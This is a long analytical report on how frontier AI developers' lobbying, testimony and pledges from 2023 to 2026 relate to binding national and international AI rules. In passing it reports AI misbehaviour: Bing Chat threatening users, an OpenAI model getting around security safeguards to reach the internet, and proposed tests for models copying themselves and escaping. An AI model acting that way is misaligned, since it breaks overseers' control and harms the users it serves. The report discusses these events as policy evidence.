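# AI developers' lobbying and public positions as signals for binding international rules, 2023 to 2026

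## What a company's position can reveal about binding AI rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, have taken a position on nearly every proposal to regulate them since 2023. They have asked for international oversight, fought particular laws, paid lobbyists, signed pledges and, late in 2026, called for limits on their own work. International oversight here means any arrangement in which a body or agreement beyond one state sets, checks or enforces rules on developers. In the same years, governments tried both voluntary commitments, which no court or inspector can enforce, and binding limits, which are rules on developing or releasing AI that carry legal force and a penalty. Company positions might help predict when governments will accept binding limits across borders, or they might be noise or advertising.

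Five groups of developers matter most. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, released its Llama models for anyone to download, so a rule about releasing models affects it differently from the others. The Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, answer to a different government, and American firms measure their lead against them. The set of leading developers changes. In early 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and "perhaps Meta and xAI" (Elon Musk's company) as able to train the leading models, and thought DeepSeek might be joining them.

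### Why a forecaster would watch the companies

Developers know things that governments don't, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) distinguishes two gaps in governments' knowledge. Agencies struggle to hire and keep people who understand current systems, and even a well-staffed agency would not know how firms tune deployed models or weigh one risk against another. Only the firms have that knowledge, so officials ask them. When a developer says that a model it has tested is dangerous, it may be reporting something no ministry could have found out.

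Companies can also obstruct regulation. On 2 June 2026, a US executive order called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying cut it. If that is right, industry pressure weakened a scheme that was already voluntary.

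The companies also expect the rules to apply to them, so they have reason to work out what a clause would cost before anyone else does. A change in what they will accept may show what they think is coming. All of this makes their positions worth reading but hard to trust, because the companies know the most and can block the most, which gives them the strongest reason to slant what they tell people.

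### What a signal costs

A signal is an observable act that should change our estimate of how likely a later event is. If a company that has ignored a bill for a year hires lobbyists to work on it, an observer should think the bill more likely to reach a vote. Some signals are cheap talk, meaning statements that are about as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. A chief executive can tell a conference that AI needs global rules just as easily if he doesn't want them. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it, such as holding back a finished product for months while rivals sell theirs.

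CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition. It counts a statement or action as costly if backing down would hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation, and it lists four ways of incurring such costs. A sender can bind itself with a public commitment. It can spend money at the start that it cannot recover, as with a large test facility, or spread its spending over time, as with continuing verification of its systems. It can also spend money up front and recover some of it later, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

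A public pledge ties a company's hands only if somebody punishes the company for dropping it. Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that it promised only to match its competitors' efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by The Next Web that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The retreat may have hurt Anthropic's reputation, but it did not keep investors away. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A voluntary pledge is therefore closer to cheap talk than CSET's definition implies.

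### Seven kinds of evidence, from cheap to dear

The general statement costs least. In September 2026 Altman published his views on slowing AI development, which The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported at length. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and wanted government help with international coordination. A reader still could not tell which bill he would back or what an auditor could forbid. (The same post did contain one factual claim, that OpenAI now writes an explicit argument for safety before large training runs. Claims of that sort are worth more than the sentiment around them, because someone can check them.)

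Testimony carries slightly more risk for a company than other public statements, because legislators ask questions and lying to Congress is a crime. But a truthful witness can still choose to talk about distant catastrophe, which leaves less time for present liability. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) makes a similar complaint about technology executives, including those of OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and describes their testimony as promoting industry-friendly interpretations of AI risk.

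A written reply to a government consultation takes staff time and leaves a detailed record under the company's name. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that different types of commenter cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal consultations and proposed rules about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the idea that firms overwhelm regulators with technical material. It is weaker evidence about firms' information advantage, because their most valuable knowledge is unpublished and cannot be cited.

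A company's written reply can hide what the company knows but has not published. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Replies are also better evidence of what a firm wants than of what it will get. In a study by Love of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

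When a company supports a named bill, it commits itself to specific text that anyone can later compare with its conduct. But its support can hide which alternative it wanted to avoid. According to Dickinson, California legislators rushed the state's consumer privacy act through in 2018 because they feared voters would approve a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, funded by a wealthy property developer. Lobbyists and industry insiders had drafted some of the act's language. A technology firm that backed the act that summer might have cared about privacy, or it might have wanted to avoid the initiative.

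A company or state gives up a good deal by signing an enforceable agreement but may give up nothing by signing a declaration. In February 2026 the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the non-binding Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Signatures on non-binding declarations therefore belong at the bottom of the ranking, next to general statements.

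Political spending shows how much a company cares, because it cannot recover the money, but not which outcome it wants. US law requires quarterly lobbying disclosures that give the amount, the issues and the bodies contacted, but a filer need not record whether it supported or opposed a bill. Sums that look large to a legislator can also be trivial relative to a developer's revenue.

Of the evidence a company can give, delaying its own product requires the greatest sacrifice. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building one) from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human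 control?*, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet, and it also said the pause had set it back against competitors.

Even so, a delay can mislead in several ways. It may be only partial. UA.News notes that Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going, which wins back some of the lost time. It may also not be the company's choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances that outsiders don't see sometimes force Anthropic's decisions. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. Finally, holding a product back can help to sell it. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts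 that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged too capable at hacking for broad release and offered only to selected partners. Some in Silicon Valley had already accused Amodei of overhyping risks to boost his business. He rejects the charge in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, though warnings about a real danger can also bring good publicity.

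### Five motives for asking to be regulated

When a developer asks for binding rules, the most direct explanation is that it believes the danger is real. It may also want its rivals bound by a restraint it would accept anyway, so that it can be cautious without falling behind. It may want rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. It may prefer the rule it is asking for to a stricter one already on the way. Or it may want to delay regulation by asking for rules at a level of government that isn't close to passing any.

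The classic worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain, is that it keeps newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This can happen without bribery, because a regulated firm has far more at stake in a rule than any single voter, so only the firm organises. Dickinson adds that dominant technology companies offer regulators their own internal practices as the standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. His article argues for less legislation in general, and he chooses cases that support that argument. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

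Governments also use the capture argument. In his speech to the Delhi summit, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". A developer's call for rules can therefore give a reluctant government a reason to reject them.

Casper and colleagues describe how industries in past fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change called for more evidence mainly to delay action. They see a similar pattern in AI policy, and quote California's governor, who appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. They also warn against treating all such calls as delay tactics, since many people who ask for more evidence do want it.

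One sentence can serve all of these motives. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but added that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent process to be set by statute.

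Nothing in the wording of Anthropic's statement favours one reading of its motives over another. A company that feared its own technology would write it, but so would one that had just lost two products while its competitors kept theirs, because a statute would cover the competitors too. The process would presumably involve testing on the scale that Anthropic describes in the statement, thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards, which a start-up could hardly pay for. A statute with clear grounds would also be gentler than a letter that arrives at 5:21 p.m. without details. It would have to pass Congress, which had not required any safety testing of commercial developers when CBS News interviewed Amodei.

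A company's conduct can slowly rule out some explanations for its position. Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing the frontier committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators in. The slowing itself depended on other companies and governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made that its main criticism. Anthropic's decision to delay training in November, which it took alone, weakens the idea that it would accept restraint only if rivals did. Yet the company also gave itself a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successor, while asking Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. One would expect that gap from a firm that wants to bind its rivals, but also from a frightened firm that thinks a long wait taken alone would hand the lead to somebody careless.

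According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. However, a rule that applies only to frontier developers does not cover his own company. It would affect challengers that grew to frontier size. There are few of these, so the barrier is real but narrower than he suggests.

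### A scale of commitment

The six-step commitment scale is used to compare positions as different as a treaty proposal and a refusal to attend a meeting. It places each actor according to the furthest rule that the actor backs.

| Step | A government at this step | A company at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Refusal | Rejects rules and talks alike | Opposes any new rule on its models |
| 1. Talks | Attends a forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Joins discussions, promises nothing |
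| 2. Non-binding declaration or pledge | Signs a text such as the Delhi Declaration | Makes a voluntary commitment |
| 3. Binding law at home or in the EU | Passes or backs a statute with penalties | Supports such a statute |
| 4. Binding international rule without inspection | Accepts a treaty limit that each state checks from outside | Supports such a treaty |
| 5. Binding international rule with inspection | Admits foreign or international inspectors | Supports inspectors with access to its own systems |

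Arms control best illustrates the difference between steps 4 and 5. Under the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and monitored each other by satellite, without inspectors. In his September essay, Amodei compared an international speed limit on self-improving AI to those agreements and thought it just barely possible, according to Infobae. That comparison puts his proposal at step 4.

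Two cases are hard to place on the scale. One is the American order of June 2026, which came from the same administration that had totally rejected global governance in February. The order had legal force, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (2026) calls it the first major use of export-control law directly on AI models instead of chips. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone in order to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

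The order should not move the United States to step 3, because it was a letter to one company, set no published standard that other companies could follow, and lasted only 18 days. Ten days before it, the administration's general policy for the industry was to request voluntary testing. The country therefore stays at step 2, with a note that the government will compel a single firm when alarmed. That note matters for forecasts of domestic law, but it may be evidence against binding international rules. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days because of the order.

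OpenAI is the opposite case. In May 2023 its leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, which is step 5. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want a single national or global rule and dislike fifty state ones. But no government was about to create the authority, whereas the California bill was close to becoming law, so only the opposition had immediate consequences. A score of 5 alone would hide this difference, so each score has to come with a note on the kind of evidence behind it. When a company backs a distant rule and resists an imminent one, its position on the imminent rule deserves more weight.

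### Lead, lag and common cause

Once positions are on one scale, they can be compared by date. A company position leads if it comes before the matching government step, and lags if it comes after. Order in time is weak evidence of influence, because both may have a common cause. A serious incident, for example, could move companies and governments at the same time without either influencing the other.

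Mythos illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic restricted the model on 7 April 2026, about two months before the government restricted its successors on 12 June. But concern about the same hacking abilities prompted both decisions, and the government might well have acted in June even without Anthropic's April warning. Alternatively, officials may have first learned of the problem from that warning, in which case the company did lead in the sense that matters to a forecaster.

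There are three competing explanations of how company positions relate to binding AI rules. In the first, companies lead. They see the danger first, their change of position makes a rule politically easier to adopt, and governments follow, so a new company statement should raise the forecast of binding rules. In the second, companies lag. They endorse whatever rules they expect governments to adopt and try to soften them, so a forecaster who already watches governments learns little from their statements. In the third, incidents and jumps in capability push companies and governments to act at the same time. Company statements would then cluster around government steps without causing them, and would help a forecaster only where developers had noticed the event before the public did.

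## 2023: developers ask for licences and an international agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate his company when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". At least four senators supported a new federal agency for AI that day, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

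### The agency OpenAI described

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records Altman's three. He wanted a new regulator that would license work on models above a set level of capability and could withdraw those licences. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. His third proposal was for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

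When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence, Altman said the amount of computing power used to build a model would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

That agency would have been American, and Altman was vaguer about international oversight. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent and argued that the United States could set standards other countries would need to join, because of the chip supply chain and its power over the companies. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman answered that oversight did not have to come from a world organisation, so long as some set of controls had global effect.

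Six days later, Altman made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant systems far more capable than any human-level AI. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security levels. It would cover any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, but they gave no number for either threshold.

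The three founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. That idea attracted little notice in 2023 but looks more important now, because several developers were calling for a limit on pace in late 2026.

OpenAI's founders proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and leaving each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say. They judged that existing systems carried risks in line with those of other internet technologies. Altman had similarly told Senator Mazie Hirono at the hearing that licences were not for what current models could do, so the regime OpenAI was asking for would not have applied to any of its existing products.

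A company that feared only future systems would draw the line there. So would one that wanted to look responsible without delaying anything it was selling. The timetable doesn't help to tell them apart. OpenAI expected to need the authority "eventually", after companies had first adopted parts of the scheme voluntarily and individual countries had then made it law. The proposal therefore reaches step 5 of the commitment scale only after passing through steps 2 and 3, with no date for any of them. (By his 2025 testimony Altman was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.)

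### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and can order them to close. The international authority OpenAI proposed could restrict AI deployment, so it would have needed powers the IAEA lacks.

Altman told the senators that "we've done it before", but the nuclear inspection system took a long time to build and placed the fewest demands on the strongest states. The nuclear agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections took effect only in 1970. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers, so an AI agency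 would have to inspect them most closely.

The main objection to the agency model is that inspectors could not verify compliance. Enriching uranium takes large plants and material that instruments can detect, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sets out the difficulties. States may refuse to join because they expect others to cheat in secret, or because they fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to an adversary. Talks on verification are always hard, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and often fail, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

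Building a frontier model should be hard to hide because it takes an enormous amount of computing power, which requires specialised chips from a few suppliers and data centres that draw a lot of electricity. OpenAI wrote that tracking computing power and energy "could go a long way". Ho and colleagues thought inspectors might detect large training runs by overseeing data centres, and that automated monitoring might let them examine a run closely without exposing its secrets.

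This is a good reply for the most advanced models at any given time, but it weakens as a model ages. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. An agency that kept its threshold at the same level of capability would have to find a growing number of small developers. If it raised the threshold to keep that number manageable, it would stop monitoring models it had recently considered dangerous.

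OpenAI's founders cited the same trend to argue that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence. Because the cost falls each year and more developers join, they said, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime". An agency that must find everyone above a threshold faces a smaller version of that problem. It could still be worth having, because supervising the few largest developers is much easier than stopping every developer. The agency would provide some years of oversight at the frontier, but those who set it up should not expect it to contain a capability permanently.

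### Other developers wanted other things

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not agree on how to address that risk.

Google opposed a new American agency within weeks. The Commerce Department had asked in April for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Google's reply, quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, supported "a hub-and-spoke approach" instead of a "Department of AI". The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards lab, and the spokes would be existing regulators. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) reports Google's argument that AI raises different problems in banking than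 in health care, and that the existing regulators of those industries know them best.

That argument is reasonable for a tool that screens loan applications, but weaker for a general model that could help with bioweapons, because no existing regulator was responsible for that risk. Another central weakness of the scheme was that NIST lacks the authority to enforce rules, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out.

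In July Google and IBM both told the White House that they strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator", according to MeriTalk. IBM's Christina Montgomery had already said at Altman's hearing that she did not think a new agency was needed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was in favour of one. This split is awkward for the simplest theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that the biggest companies will all favour licences that newcomers cannot afford. Google could have afforded a licence as easily as anyone. It may have worried more about a regulator devoted to AI than about start-ups. (In June 2026 it proposed a body to check developers' safeguards before release, in Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.)

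The July paper by Ho and colleagues shows that people inside Google's own laboratory were thinking well beyond the company's filing. Three of its authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, with most of the others at universities. It is a piece of research and committed neither company to anything. It describes four possible institutions:

- A commission of experts would establish what scientists know about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI.
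- A governance organisation would set international standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A partnership between governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
- A joint research project would give safety researchers the computing power and the models they need.

Only the governance organisation could produce binding limits, and Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring it could use. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Or the organisation could check whether each country had adopted adequate rules and was enforcing them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The most intrusive option was to send inspectors to data centres. Ho and colleagues warned that more intrusive monitoring would make agreement harder to reach.

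The aviation model deserves more attention than it got in 2023 because it gives states a reason to join. States can bar flights from countries that fail the aviation body's standards, and Ho and colleagues suggested that they could likewise restrict imports of AI from countries without certification. A government that disliked the rules might accept them to keep its companies' export markets. Ho and colleagues thought that starting with a club of like-minded countries would speed up decisions but might make it harder to bring in others later. China is the most important of those other countries for frontier AI.

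In an October 2023 interview with the Guardian, Hassabis proposed similar ideas, to be introduced in stages. He would start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. An expert panel of this kind is step 1 on the scale. Later he wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, for research on AI safety, and perhaps one day something like the IAEA to audit systems. The binding part again came last, and Hassabis proposed it more tentatively than OpenAI had.

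Amodei concentrated on what Washington could do soon. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), dated 25 July, opens by describing Anthropic as a company that aims to lead by example. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) summarises his requests as policies to secure the AI supply chain and testing of the most powerful models, with government funding for the testing. A legal duty to test would be step 3. Amodei also warned the senators that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. This timescale makes his testimony more useful to a forecaster than OpenAI's post, because a later reader can check whether the danger appeared within that period and whether Anthropic's requests became more urgent as it approached.

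Meta argued that releasing models openly was good for safety, because outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine and because open models prevent a few firms from controlling the technology. On 18 July it released Llama 2, a model that most businesses could download and use for free. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said public fears went beyond what current models could do. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October that regulating research and development would be counterproductive, and accused those who wanted it of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety.

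Licensing threatened Meta's approach more than its rivals'. OpenAI runs its models on its own or its partners' servers and can switch them off if an agency withdraws a licence, but Meta cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta could afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising. It would have had strong commercial reasons to oppose licences even if open release had no safety benefits, though this doesn't refute the argument for openness.

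### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

While Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation, the European Union was finishing the AI Act, a comprehensive law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Legislators then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models, which can serve both harmless and dangerous uses.

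In June 2023 TIME published documents that it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. According to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried aloud that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September 2022 the company followed up with a seven-page white paper, which contained four main requests:

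- The Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as high-risk in themselves.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
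- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review, should escape the high-risk label.

OpenAI got most of this in the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. "They got what they asked for", Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It dropped the amendment on human-like content and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Makers of "foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models, had a shorter list of duties. They had to prevent illegal output, disclose copyrighted training material and assess risks.

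However, the documents don't show that OpenAI caused these changes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same main point, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use. The timing also weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because the white paper predates Altman's testimony by eight months and was written before ChatGPT came out. It is also compatible with what he told the Senate, since GPT-3 was well below any threshold he had in mind. The request for quick safety updates was sensible.

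In the documents, OpenAI also described its precautions to the officials at length and appeared to suggest that these should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the company boasts of its safety work but objects to proposals to make that work the legal minimum. When a company already takes a precaution, a law requiring it mainly removes the company's freedom to stop. OpenAI's resistance suggests that it valued that freedom, at least in 2022.

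In the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and said he had many criticisms of the text. Within days he withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave. The threat was hard to believe because leaving would have meant giving up one of the world's richest markets to competitors. Three weeks later Parliament approved its version of the Act by a large majority.

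The strongest late resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a young developer to protect in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. Governments that had supported regulation in general became less willing once it applied to a company of their own, which is an early warning for anyone forecasting international limits.

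Negotiators still reached a deal on 8 December. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, though open models are exempt from some of this. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

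So the EU reached step 3 with a law that resembles part of Altman's request, because it sets stricter rules above a threshold. But the law does not require licences, and it covers models that were already on sale, which his proposal would have exempted.

### What governments agreed to elsewhere

Outside the EU, the main government steps of 2023 came in one summer announcement and a burst of activity around 1 November.

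| Date | Step | Who took part | What it bound them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Nothing enforceable. The companies pledged to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content |
| 30 October | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Seven large democracies and the EU, for developers anywhere to follow | Nothing enforceable. The code lists eleven actions, including risk assessment, incident monitoring and public reporting |
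| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110 | Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A legal duty to tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nothing enforceable. Signatories resolved to identify risks together and to develop their own policies |

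The companies made the White House commitments four days before Amodei's hearing. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) records that Blumenthal used the hearing to commend the administration for recognising the need to act. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other model on the market. The companies said that they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Meta had released Llama 2 for free three days before the commitments, and signing them did not require it to change that model.

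President Biden's executive order was the only one of the four with legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report their test results, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release, even if the results were bad. The reporting threshold was ten times higher than the EU's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American one. The order initially affected no known model, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

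Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. Five months later, the American government could require developers to report on the most powerful future models, but no government, in the EU or elsewhere, created the licensing agency. This suggests that company requests are a poor predictor of what governments will do, even when senators of both parties welcome them at the time. OpenAI's testimony may have made the reporting duty easier to adopt, and who moved first depends partly on whether it did.

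At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". For both countries this was step 2. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that governments should help test new models before and after release. This arrangement was also voluntary, and China did not take part.

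## 2024: voluntary pledges in Seoul and opposition to a California bill

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release an AI model if they could not keep its most severe risks under control. By August, three of them, OpenAI, Google and Meta, were opposing a California bill that would have turned much of that promise into law. The pledge and the bill overlap enough that we can use them to test whether companies that supported safety in general would also support a binding law when a legislature was ready to vote on it.

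### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral signed, along with developers from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said it was "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures" (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

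AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the text of the pledges. Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Each company would publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The pledges went further than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to test their models but did not promise to stop developing or deploying them if the risks were too high.

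But each company set its own thresholds. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", though nobody outside the company could reject a threshold as too high. If two developers found the same danger in similar models, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either breaking its pledge. The next day 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds before the French summit, as Freshfields reports, but they had none in place when it opened.

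The pledges carried no penalties or inspections, and a company that changed its approach only had to publish its reasons. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, listed the companies that had published safety policies. The list included ten of the sixteen original signatories. Zhipu and Mistral were among the six missing.

The Chinese government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it signed neither of the two statements that governments issued in Seoul. Zhipu's signature was therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

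### The duties in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Nobody had announced a model that large. (Meta put the training of its biggest, Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.)

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the bill's text as amended in August. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision.

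Before training, a developer would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

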